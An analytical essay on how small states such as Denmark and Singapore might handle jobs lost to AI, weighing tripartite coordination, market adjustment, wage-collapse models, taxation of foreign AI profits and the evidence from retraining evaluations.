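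The case for collective funding is stronger for workers whom a firm is about to lay off than in the poaching example. Six of the eight accountants at our logistics company are certain to leave, so the company gets nothing back from training them, though the training might be worth S$10,000 to another employer. Even a full refund would only let the company break even, so it has no reason to apply for one. A levy that refunds employers therefore won't get these workers trained, and somebody else has to buy the course, as the Swedish job security councils do.

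Singapore's levy is too small to affect a firm's decisions. It raises at most S$135 a year per employee, so a firm would need about 44 employees for its levy payments to cover one S$6,000 course a year.

### Who controls the fund

Employers and unions that run a fund jointly have to agree on who gets the money. Klausen (1987), in *State-Capacity between International Markets and Corporatism*, studied Danish welfare and industrial policy and concluded that it was "high on compensation and low on adaptation". When every important organisation has a seat, none will accept a plan that leaves out its own members, so policies become broad and everyone gets a little money.

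In 1983, for example, Denmark began a programme to bring computers and artificial intelligence into its industries. The government sent the money through three existing joint agencies, which judged applications much as they always had. Even by a generous count, only about 14% of Denmark's industrial subsidies went to selected targets in 1986. A training fund run the same way would give each sector its usual share, even in a year when accountancy and customer service needed most of the money.

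A defender of joint bodies could reply that Klausen also blamed Danish governments, which had little interest in steering the economy. And Schwartz describes how policy eventually changed substantially across the seven countries in the 1990s, often while keeping the principle of compensation.

Klausen argued that Denmark would have to loosen the joint networks to respond quickly, and the political parties settled the 2025 job centre reform without unions or employers. In both Denmark and Singapore, much of the ability to act fast comes from the state's power to proceed without unions and employers, which weakens the case for crediting tripartism.

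### Notice and forecasts

A company that has bought invoicing software knows before its accountants do which jobs will go, but it has reasons to keep quiet, since its best people might leave early. Joint institutions can get companies to share some of this information. Schwartz describes how, after the Second World War, central employers' organisations and unions gave European governments access to information that firms might otherwise have kept to themselves. The government's presence in wage talks also made bargains more likely to hold.

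Ng told parliament that when firms gave early notice of layoffs, unions and e2i had sometimes lined up vacancies before workers' last day. He also described an IT manager, Mr Hong, whose employer moved its IT support abroad and who soon found work as an IT manager in healthcare. This is an example of good matching but not of retraining, because Hong's new job was much the same as his old one.

The change Singapore is considering is modest by Danish or Swedish standards. Ng asked that firms notify the government before an employee's last working day, and Tan said he would like notification "before or by" that day. Notification on the last day would leave the government no time to help the employee before unemployment begins.

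Ng's plan for forecasting is more ambitious. It would combine trade associations' reports on AI adoption, companies' data on job redesign and what unions hear from workers to tell people which roles are likely to disappear and where the new ones are. The classic objection, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that markets process information about change faster than any bureaucracy can. Schwartz argues that postwar governments could still plan because they were copying American mass production and so knew roughly what was coming.

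Nobody has a model like that to copy for AI. Lau suggested that a worker in data entry or customer service could move into healthcare administration, because healthcare needs human skills. Nursing does, but the administration is largely records, appointments and bills, which AI can handle about as well in a hospital as in a logistics company.

Hayek's objection applies less to advance notice than to forecasting, because the firm has already made its decision and only has to disclose it. Advocates can also say that a joint forecast only has to be better than what one accountant could work out alone, which is a low standard. However, a wrong official forecast sends thousands of people to the same course, whereas people who guess for themselves don't all make the same mistake.

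### Trust

The remaining premise, that workers who trust the safety net will resist technology less, is the closest to Katzenstein's. Gan's version was that "an open economy can remain open only if the people benefit from it". Ng said in his closing speech that Singapore's model works because the partners trust one another, and he thanked a fellow member for describing countries where a lack of such trust had blocked change.

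Schwartz objects that managing an economy by agreement takes experts and insiders, and that voters come to resent them. His main example is the Wassenaar accord of 1982, in which Dutch unions accepted wage restraint in return for promises of investment. The accord fixed the country's employment problem. Wim Kok, one of its architects, later became prime minister and dismissed the populist Pim Fortuyn as media hype. In 2002 voters punished Kok's Labour Party severely.

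Schwartz thinks that similar resentment fed anti-immigrant parties in the other small states. He adds that the memory of the 1930s had faded, capital had become more mobile and populations more mixed, so people felt less obliged to sacrifice for one another.

Immigration may explain those votes better than wage agreements do, and Schwartz himself gives it a large role. He also credits cooperation in the small states with delaying the growth of inequality, and cites evidence that populist voters drift back to traditional parties when unemployment rises. If that still holds, consensus might be stronger during a shock than before it.

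But the partners can trust one another without workers trusting them. Singapore's union chief and ministers already work closely together, yet a laid-off professional may judge all of them by whether any money arrives. Ng put the median pay of professionals, managers and executives at about S$8,400 a month in 2025, so more than half of them earn too much to qualify for the jobseeker allowance.

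## The case for leaving adjustment to the market

Advocates of market adjustment accept that automation will hurt some workers, such as accountants who are laid off. But they expect workers and firms to make better decisions about how to adjust than a committee would, because workers and firms bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

### Churn

The argument starts with ordinary job turnover. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, said on the bank's podcast that American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million. He expects AI to displace 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. That is 1.5 million a year, which would add about 5% to annual job losses. Employers could offset this by creating jobs 5% faster.

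*Danish Flexicurity* (Kreiner and Svarer, 2022) puts annual labour turnover at 22% in Denmark, against 20% in the United States. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market* (Renault, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimates that around a fifth of Danish workers are at risk of losing their jobs to AI. If all of them lost their jobs over ten years, AI would displace 2% of the workforce a year, less than a tenth of normal turnover.

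The same calculation gives a much worse result if automation is fast. If that fifth lost their jobs within two years, 10% would be displaced each year, nearly half of normal turnover. American employers would have to create jobs 25% faster to reabsorb Briggs's 15 million. Briggs also says the forecast depends on job losses being spread out enough. On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu objected that no law of economics guarantees that job creation will keep up.

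Turnover figures also make moving look easier than it is for an established employee. Danmarks Statistik (2025), the Danish statistics office, found that 63.6% of the oldest group of workers had been in their jobs for more than nine years. People may change jobs less often when they are nervous. Danish turnover stayed high even after the recession of 2008–2009, according to IZA World of Labor's *A flexicurity labor market during recession*, but the unemployment insurance fund Krifa has more recently reported falling turnover despite low unemployment. Krifa also said that Danish unemployment insurance funds gained almost 21,000 members in the second half of 2025.

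### Adjustment without a programme

If automation is slow, an occupation can shrink through ordinary turnover, as typing did. Students choose other subjects and firms stop replacing people who leave. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) finds that Danish firms that adopted AI early have grown more slowly than before because they have not replaced people who left.

In *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market*, a 2023 report for the Swedish research institute SNS, Fredriksson, Graetz and colleagues report that many workers in shrinking occupations moved to occupations where demand was stronger, and on average they did not suffer large long-run income losses.

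Other firms then have to hire. A logistics company that saves on accounting may cut its prices or open another depot, and its customers may spend their savings elsewhere. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, sees the country's steady total employment as a sign that people AI adopters didn't hire found jobs at other firms, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). This evidence is weak so far, because the shrinking firms employ too few people to change the national total much, whether or not those who weren't hired found other jobs.

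Changes in relative wages are supposed to do much of what a planner would otherwise do. If bookkeepers' pay falls, a 19-year-old has a reason to study something else, and a small firm that could never afford a bookkeeper can hire one. Pay won't necessarily fall, though. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that it depends on which part of the job is automated. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of taxi driving, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job, pay fell and the number of drivers grew. Spellcheckers took over the easy part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders on better pay.

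A market that adjusts through lower wages may still fail to absorb accountants, because someone who stays in bookkeeping for two-thirds of their old salary does not have comparable work.

### What committees get wrong

Market advocates also doubt that a committee would spend a training budget well. Sweden's negotiated study grant is a possible example. Fredriksson and colleagues write that it pays 80% of previous wages, up to a ceiling, to anyone who has worked for at least eight years. They think it is unlikely to reach the people who most need retraining, and they want to replace it with a much better targeted policy. Older and less-educated workers are less willing to take courses, and older workers have fewer years in which to benefit. The grant is likely to go to people who would have studied anyway, in which case much of the spending is deadweight.

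Negotiated rules can also favour people who already have jobs. Denmark has no statutory minimum wage, but unions and employers agree on minimum rates. Few 17-year-olds have a say in these agreements, which apply the adult rate from the age of 18. Kreiner and Svarer report that average hourly pay jumps by 40% at that age and that a third of those in work lose their jobs. Employment takes two years to return to its earlier level.

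An accounting graduate earns far more than the minimum, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to professionals, though the bargaining problem might. A union can fight a list of six layoffs, but nobody at the logistics company represents the two graduates it would have hired next year.

The claim that workers know more than planners is less secure. Fredriksson and colleagues say it is fairly easy to predict that older, less-educated manufacturing workers in rural areas will suffer most from a layoff. These workers tend to overestimate their chances of finding a job, so they may not search hard enough during their notice period. A government can therefore know who needs help without knowing which occupations will grow. It may know less about who will need help because of AI, which the same economists expect to affect highly educated office workers more than earlier automation did.

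### Short-time work

A short-time work scheme pays part of employees' wages when their employer cuts their hours instead of their jobs. Sweden introduced such a subsidy during the pandemic and has since made it permanent. Fredriksson and colleagues warned that it could needlessly slow structural change and so reduce long-run productivity growth. They would rather help workers find new jobs quickly than preserve jobs in shrinking firms.

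Subsidizing short hours makes sense in a pandemic, because the customers will probably come back and the company will need its experienced staff. But if software now reconciles a logistics company's invoices, that work isn't coming back. Keeping its eight accountants on short hours would delay their search for other jobs, perhaps until every other logistics company had bought the same software. Sweden reserves the subsidy for temporary difficulties, but officials can't easily distinguish a temporary fall in orders from the start of a permanent one.

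The warning is about a risk, without a measured effect. A defender of short-time work could add that it lets people look for a job while they still have one. Notice periods do this too, with the advantage of ending on a known date, and the Swedish economists say that longer notice shortens unemployment and reduces the loss of earnings.

### What the state would still pay for

Most market advocates accept public unemployment benefits, because private insurers would attract mainly people who expected to lose their jobs. But these advocates would limit how long the benefits last. Fredriksson and colleagues found that generous benefits tend to lengthen unemployment without leading to better jobs.

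Supporters of market adjustment would fund basic education, since children can't borrow against their future wages and a good general education makes it easier to change occupation later. They also favour portable credentials, meaning certificates that any employer recognises. A new employer can't observe what an accountant learned in eight years at a previous firm. A certificate solves part of this problem cheaply, without the state having to choose the accountant's next occupation.

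The Swedish economists would go a little further and fund short courses, closely linked to occupations still in demand, for older and less-educated workers. They cite recent evaluations that found such courses effective.

### Are Danish workers more mobile?

If flexicurity works as claimed, Danes should change occupation readily, because losing a job is less frightening. *Danish Flexicurity and Occupational Mobility* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) compared people in Denmark and the United States who moved directly from one employer to another between 2011 and 2019.

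The Danish data came from payroll records, in which employers report each worker's occupation. The American data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey in which people describe their work and a coder assigns an occupation. The two countries classify occupations differently, so the economists first built a common list of 209.

Coding errors were a bigger problem. If one coder files a worker under bookkeeping and another files the same work under general office work a month later, the data show a career change that never happened. The economists estimated how often coders confuse each pair of occupations and used the estimates to remove the false moves. Among Americans who changed employer, this lowered the share who seemed to move between fairly broad occupational groups from 48% to 33%.

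The Danish figure was 26%, about a fifth lower than the American one. Danes also change employers about a fifth less often. In any month, a Dane is therefore 60–65% as likely as an American to move to a new employer and a new occupation, but about 90% as likely to move to a new employer in the same occupation. Many moves cancel out, as when one person leaves sales for office work and another does the reverse. The net flow from shrinking to growing occupations was 55–65% of the American rate.

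Denmark may be a poor model for adjusting to cognitive automation. Its labour market seems good at getting an accountant another accounting job, but such moves become harder when every firm needs fewer accountants. Licensing rules don't explain why Danes switch occupations less than Americans, since they cover about 14% of occupations in Denmark and 45% in the United States. Danish pay differences are small, so people may gain less by switching, but a comparison of two countries can't establish this.

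The study also leaves out people who spend several months unemployed, who matter most here. It counts moves into worse occupations as mobility, just like moves into better ones.

### Lasting losses

The most serious objection to the market view is that Americans who lose their jobs to technology commonly move into worse occupations. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by two Goldman Sachs economists who followed more than 20,000 Americans. Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced. The displaced workers often ended up in more routine work.

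The losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupation more readily. Workers who took vocational training within three years had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade, though people who sign up for training may already be more determined.

*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to seven European countries. It matches each worker who left an establishment that lost 30% or more of its staff in a year to a similar worker who had not lost a job this way, and compares the two over time. The workers who left were aged 50 or under and had been in the job for at least three years. The figures below exclude unemployment benefit.

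| | Earnings loss after 1 year (%) | Earnings loss after 5 years (%) | Employment gap after 5 years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 17.7 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | 20.7 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| France | 19.9 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Austria | 39.1 | 22.0 | 9.1 |
| Portugal | 35.7 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| Italy | 39.3 | 27.7 | 17.7 |
| Spain | 45.7 | 32.6 | 15.6 |

Much of the southern European loss comes from people who never work again. After five years, Danes who did find work earned about 4% less per day than the workers they were matched with, which most people would call comparable pay.

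Denmark and Sweden have the smallest losses, and a press release from VATT (2022), a Finnish institute that took part in the research, suggested that labour market policies could narrow the differences. But Austria, one of Katzenstein's seven countries and a textbook case of social partnership, has losses nearly twice as large as France's. The estimates also depend on the comparison group. Danish losses more than double if the matched group includes only workers who stayed with the same employer for the next five years, as some earlier studies required.

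The scale of layoffs also seems to matter. Fredriksson and colleagues say that the typical Swedish layoff has no long-run effect on earnings, but that large ones, such as plant closures, reduce earnings for many years. If one company dismisses six accountants, that is a typical layoff. If two hundred companies dismiss their accountants in the same year, the effect on those accountants is probably closer to that of a plant closure.

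### Denmark before 1994

Krogstrup, the Danish central bank governor, credits Denmark's easy hiring and firing, and its workers' habit of changing jobs, with softening the effects of AI. According to ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (2026), an Israeli report of a Bloomberg interview, she also said that European countries must combine such flexibility with income security. Denmark does so on a large scale. Kreiner and Svarer put its spending on active labour market policy at 2% of GDP, against 0.1% in the United States, and its benefits last four times as long as American ones.

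A market advocate could reply that the freedom to dismiss workers is what keeps unemployment low, and that the programmes are an expensive extra. Denmark had something close to this before 1994. Dismissal was easy and benefits were generous, but training and job programmes were voluntary and usually began only when benefits were about to run out. Unemployment averaged more than 10% between 1980 and 1994. The 1994 reform made participation compulsory and much more frequent, and later governments shortened the benefit period. Unemployment averaged 4.4% over the 15 years to 2020. Kreiner and Svarer attribute most of the fall to the programmes.

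The old system wasn't quite what market advocates propose, because people could stay on benefits almost indefinitely. A person whose two and a half years ran out could qualify for another two and a half by joining a programme. In the early 1990s, 40% of recipients were either unavailable for work or not looking for it. A strict time limit might have fixed much of this without any programmes, but Denmark changed both its time limit and its programmes, so its record can't separate their effects.

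Even where the programmes succeed, little of the success comes from retraining. In a Danish randomised trial that Kreiner and Svarer describe, the most effective elements were help with job search and the prospect of compulsory activity, which led people to find work before the activity began. A market advocate could accept the compulsory meetings and still refuse to pay for a conversion course. That is probably right for an accountant when other firms are hiring accountants, but when they aren't, searching harder mostly changes which accountant gets the job.

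## The case that neither works if human labour loses its value

Coordination and market adjustment both depend on displaced workers, such as accountants, having other occupations to move to. Pessimists conclude that if AI takes over those occupations too, governments should worry less about moving workers and more about who receives the income that used to be wages.

No country has been through this, so the argument depends on economic models, which disagree about how far wages would fall.

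### When wages rise, stall or collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can. As AI improves, machines can do more of the tasks, starting with those that need the least computing power. The economy needs all of the tasks, so doing one faster helps little if the others are slow. For example, an accounting firm whose software drafts a thousand reports an hour can't send them out faster than its partners can sign them.

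Automation then has two opposing effects on wages. Machines do far more of the tasks they take over, which raises the value of labour in the remaining tasks. But workers also crowd into those remaining tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labour.

An example economy has 100 tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines, and a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do. If *a* is the automated share of tasks, Korinek and Suh's formula gives output per worker as 1 / (*a*²/4 + (1 − *a*)²), where 4 is the number of machines per worker. The wage is (output per worker × (1 − *a*))². Both formulas assume the same degree of complementarity between tasks as most of Korinek and Suh's simulations. Output per worker and the wage are both 1 before any automation.

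| Tasks automated | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 20 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

The wage peaks at about 2.6 when machines can do 55% of the tasks. As that share rises to 80%, output rises by 38% and the wage falls by 62%. At 80%, each remaining task has as many workers as each automated task has machines, so workers are no scarcer than machines and the wage equals the return on a machine. Automating the last 20% of the tasks changes neither output nor the wage.

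Wages rise on this path without any sign that they will later fall. Korinek and Suh also model a case with ten machines per worker and tasks that depend on each other more strongly. In that case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

Both examples hold the number of machines fixed, but firms would build more, which would push wages back up. In the long run, wages hold up only if the capital stock grows at least as fast as the tasks left to people disappear. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital eventually grows at 18% a year. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in their business-as-usual scenario, wages grow at about 2%. Wages grow fastest when firms automate 9% a year, stop growing at 18%, and collapse beyond that. If capital grew at only 4% a year, wages could withstand much less automation.

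Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse, because investment can't increase their supply. When Korinek and Suh assumed in their model that such resources account for a tenth of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

They also simulated faster automation. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines get there in five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, such as office work, and the rest remain hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A Danish accountant's two years of unemployment benefit would run out long before then, though retraining would eventually be worthwhile.

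In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is less pessimistic about the level of pay. He argues that once AI can do all work, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

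The worked example fits this result, since its wage never falls below its starting value of 1, but a wage of 1 would be a large pay cut for someone who had been earning 2.6. Restrepo's guarantee applies to total wages, so accountants could lose while others gain, and the comparison is with an economy that used no computing power. He acknowledges that the guarantee may also fail if the AI economy competes with the zone for other scarce resources. Setting aside land for such a zone would be expensive in Singapore.

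Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually if computing power is the bottleneck, which gives workers time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and each new AI capability spreads immediately, an occupation can suddenly lose its scarcity value when AI becomes able to do the last task that only its members could do.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030 for a research institute at the AI company Anthropic. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, GDP is 32% larger than it would be without AI and unemployment is nearly 12% (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Workers' total income is almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher, according to the website The State of AI. In the middle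 scenario, unemployment is only 4.6%. Even in the extreme scenario, labour is far from losing its value, but unemployment is high while profits boom.

### Profits that leave the country

Denmark and Singapore mostly buy their AI from abroad, so they can't simply tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, warns that countries without advanced chips or AI developers will fall behind because they have no say in how either is taxed.

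At our logistics company, Singapore could tax the six accountants' pay of S$468,000 a year. Suppose the software that replaces them costs S$200,000. The company deducts that as a business expense, so Singapore's 17% corporate tax applies only to the S$268,000 it saves. The S$200,000 becomes income for the software's owner in another country.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled this problem for Britain, which also imports most of its AI. In the simulation, licence fees to foreign AI owners settle at about an eighth of the country's output. Corporate tax misses most of these fees because they are deductible, and a tax on robots falls on machines that earn only an ordinary return. A levy on AI revenue earned in Britain reaches the fees, as does a withholding tax on payments sent abroad.

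The owner can't avoid these taxes by moving its servers, because they depend on where the customers are. It can partly avoid them by booking the income in a low-tax country. When Wossnig assumed this was easier, the government's revenue from its full set of taxes fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. The size of these effects depends on assumed values, and Wossnig puts more weight on the ranking of the taxes, which stayed the same across a wide range of fee levels.

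If the owner reinvests untaxed fees locally, it ends up owning about 70% of the country's capital. If it takes them home as goods, the capital stays in local hands but output is about a quarter lower.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that software able to do all cognitive work would become abundant, leaving the chips and robots it runs on as the scarce input. Hardware would then earn nearly all income, and a tax on AI use would eventually raise very little. Wossnig assumes the opposite, that hardware becomes a commodity and AI developers keep the power to charge for their models. Which is right matters to a small state, because it could own hardware on its own soil but can only tax the fees for foreign models.

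If competition from freely downloadable models drives those fees down, a small state faces less risk. In Wossnig's simulation, lower fees reduce foreign ownership as effectively as a tax does, but leave the government with nothing to tax.

Growiec and colleagues also show that when AI profits go abroad, income inequality at home can fall, because the people who receive them live elsewhere. A government that watched only its inequality statistics could miss the problem.

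A small state may also find a levy hard to defend. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it, and Denmark or Singapore has less bargaining power than Canada.

### Proposals for sharing income and ownership

The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Restrepo lists it as one option, alongside treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Growiec and colleagues argue that its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it, and that a fixed payment would become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They would tie it to income from capital and fund it by taxing capital.

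Their other favoured policy is universal basic capital, which gives people shares instead of cash. They don't want people to be able to sell the shares, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a related public fund that would invest in AI companies and in companies that use AI, according to OraCore's *OpenAI's public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*. The fund would pay its returns to American citizens, so workers laid off in small states such as Denmark would not receive them.

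A small state can buy shares in foreign AI companies without anyone's permission, and Singapore already has large state investment funds. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) discusses such funds as a way to give the public a claim on AI profits, which matters more for countries that mainly import AI. A fund pays the market price for its shares, so it makes an unusual gain only if AI profits turn out higher than investors expect. It is therefore good insurance against the pessimists' scenario, in which AI is so capable that wages collapse. However, the country needs savings to buy the shares. Growiec and colleagues leave foreign investment income out of their model, so they don't assess the option that would suit Singapore best.

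In the United States, the debate has mostly been about taxing AI use. Wossnig lists proposals including the investor Mark Cuban's charge per token (the small unit of text that AI companies count and bill) and a 3% levy on revenue from AI models, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's idea, objected that AI companies define their own tokens and could count fewer of them. Prices per token have also fallen so fast that any fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too low to matter.

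*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying on consumption taxes while AI is displacing labour. These are probably the easiest taxes for a small state to collect, because they depend on what residents buy, not on who owns the AI. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the taxes would fall heavily on the people they are supposed to help unless the government returned the money to them.

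Other proposals need international agreement. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax in case profits concentrate in a few countries, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that smaller powers build advanced AI together, as European countries built aircraft through Airbus.

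Shorter hours are the remedy that employers and unions could most easily agree on by themselves. In 2024 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. In the worked example, this is possible if machines can do 80% of tasks. When everyone's hours fall by a fifth, labour becomes scarce again, so hourly pay rises by 42% and weekly pay by 13%, while output falls by only 5%. If machines can do 90% of tasks, the same cut leaves hourly pay unchanged, so weekly pay falls by a fifth. Shorter hours can therefore raise workers' incomes only while enough tasks still need people. Even in the 80% case, the return on machines falls by 9%, and investors in a small open economy might move some machines abroad.

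### Replies to the pessimists

People may still want other people to provide some services even when machines could. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that wages can keep growing under full automation if there are enough of these jobs. In the worked example, reserving 45% of tasks for people would keep the wage at its peak, but output would be about 28% lower than it could be. A small state could reserve jobs in courts and nursing homes, which face no foreign competition, but not accounting jobs at an exporter.

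Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He asks whether parents would refuse a machine's better treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. He also expects pay in these jobs to stay below the cost of automating them, so people might keep their jobs without sharing in the growth.

Many economists think the pessimists' scenario is a long way off. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much automation contributed to past growth and argue that "weak links", the tasks machines can't yet do, will slow AI's effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement over these bottlenecks explains most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and those of AI companies.

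*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses data from twelve industrialised countries to estimate that more automation would raise average wages even as labour's share of income fell. This puts those countries still to the left of the peak in the worked example. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, advises governments not to change their tax systems in anticipation of a fall in labour's share.

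The bottleneck argument is persuasive about the next few years but weaker as a long-run guarantee. AI developers can earn the most by automating the tasks that hold back the economy, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* suggests that workers in such tasks may face the highest risk. Rising wages are not a good reason to wait, because in the worked example they rise until shortly before the collapse. A country that wants an investment fund has to build it while people still earn enough to pay for it.

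Defenders of small-state institutions can also reply that compensation was always part of the institutions' purpose, and that Katzenstein's bargain does not require it to take the form of a job. If wages stopped being the main source of income, employers, unions and governments could negotiate over capital income instead, though unions would have less power if employers no longer needed their members.

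Sweden once tried to give unions a share of company ownership, and the attempt failed. In 1976 the manual workers' confederation, LO, backed a plan by its economist Rudolf Meidner for large companies to issue new shares each year to funds that the unions would control. Employers fought it hard. Parliament introduced a much weaker version in the 1980s, and a new government abolished it after the 1991 election. That plan applied to Swedish companies, and no Swedish law can make an American AI developer hand over its shares.

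Denmark's occupational pensions are a more promising model. Unions and employers set them up by collective agreement and sit on the boards, and Danish pension savings exceed a year's national output. The funds invest much of this abroad, so Danish workers already own part of the foreign companies that might automate their work. But a pension depends on what a worker has paid in, so a graduate who never finds a first job would own almost none of these savings.

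## What large evaluations of retraining found

Most of what joint bodies can offer a laid-off accountant is some form of retraining, which helps only while there are jobs to retrain for. Governments have paid for retraining for more than half a century, and economists have evaluated enough programmes to give a fairly clear idea of how well it works.

Retraining can "work" in several senses. Suppose one of our six accountants spends a year learning data analysis. They may earn more afterwards than they would have without the course, which is the effect on the participant. But during the year they earn little and probably stop applying for jobs, which economists call lock-in. They may eventually get a data analysis job that somebody else would have got, and the government may never recover what it spent. Most evaluations measure only the effect on the participant.

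### The average programme

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 207 evaluations of active labour market programmes from around the world. About half of its 857 estimates are for training, and the rest are for job search help, subsidised jobs or mixtures of these. Most of the programmes ran in the 1990s and early 2000s. Every evaluation compared participants with similar people who did not take part, and randomised trials gave much the same average results as other methods.

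| Time since the programme ended | Average effect on employment (percentage points) | Median effect (percentage points) | Share of estimates clearly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 1 to 2 years | 5.4 | 3.0 | 52% |
| Over 2 years | 8.7 | 4.9 | 61% |

The last column counts statistically significant positive results, whatever outcome the study measured. In the first year, 18% of estimates were clearly negative.

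The table overstates how long the gains keep growing because each row draws on a different set of studies. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, the effect rose between the first and second years and then levelled off. Training accounted for most of the rise, since lock-in puts trainees behind at first and they then catch up. Job search help had roughly the same modest effect throughout, and subsidised public sector jobs had little effect at any stage.

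A gain of three to five percentage points is worth having, given that the employment gap between American men over 25 with only a high school education and those with a two-year college degree is about ten points. But it means about 95 of every 100 trainees are no more likely to have a job than if they hadn't trained.

The gains from retraining also come late. An accountant who takes a year-long course after a layoff can expect the larger gain in the second year after the course ends, two to three years after losing the job. By then, two years of Danish benefit would have run out. Effects were larger for women and the long-term unemployed and smaller for older workers, so professionals who have just lost a job are not the people who gain most.

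### American federal training

Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a randomised trial of the training and job centres that the US government funded under the Workforce Investment Act. The evaluators picked 28 local areas at random so the results would hold nationwide. Between November 2011 and April 2013, they assigned more than 35,000 jobseekers to three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-to-one help from staff. The third could get both and apply for a training grant.

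Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) reported in *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs* that people with access to staff help earned more over the next 30 months than those with only basic services. Adding the offer of a training grant did not raise earnings further in that time.

The courses may still have been useful. Thirty months is a short time to judge training, and people without access to the grant could pay for a course in other ways, such as with a federal student grant. To the extent that they did, the training grant paid for courses people would have taken anyway. Fortson and colleagues also warned that the findings might have differed in a stronger economy or with more funding.

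Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer parallel to automation because it was meant for people whose jobs had permanently disappeared. From the 1960s until it lapsed in 2022, it offered training and longer unemployment benefits to Americans who lost their jobs to imports.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) used a process close to a lottery to study retraining. Laid-off workers had to petition the Labor Department for help, and an investigator decided whether imports had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved many more cases than others, and cases were assigned to them more or less at random, so two similar groups of workers from the same industry could have quite different chances of getting help. Hyman compared such groups using 20 years of earnings records for about 300,000 workers.

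Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who got none. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In areas with above-average unemployment, workers who got help were also 28 percentage points more likely to have changed industry and 20 points more likely to have moved to another local labour market.

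The annual gain shrank to nothing over ten years. It faded only in states where courses were short, and Hyman suspects the skills they taught had gone out of date. This is worrying for governments that plan short courses in AI tools, which change every few months.

Hyman estimated that two years of help cost the government about $50,000 per person on average, $20,000 for training and $30,000 for benefits. He put the annual return between 0% and 9.1% but thought the true figure was probably higher, partly because his estimate includes some people who never took up the help.

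Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, had found much worse results. They compared participants with similar people who drew only unemployment benefit. After four years, participants had nearly caught up in employment and pay but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports an estimated net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. One reason may be that the study covered people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, shortly before a recession. Many participants finished their courses during the recession, while people in the comparison group may have found work before it began.

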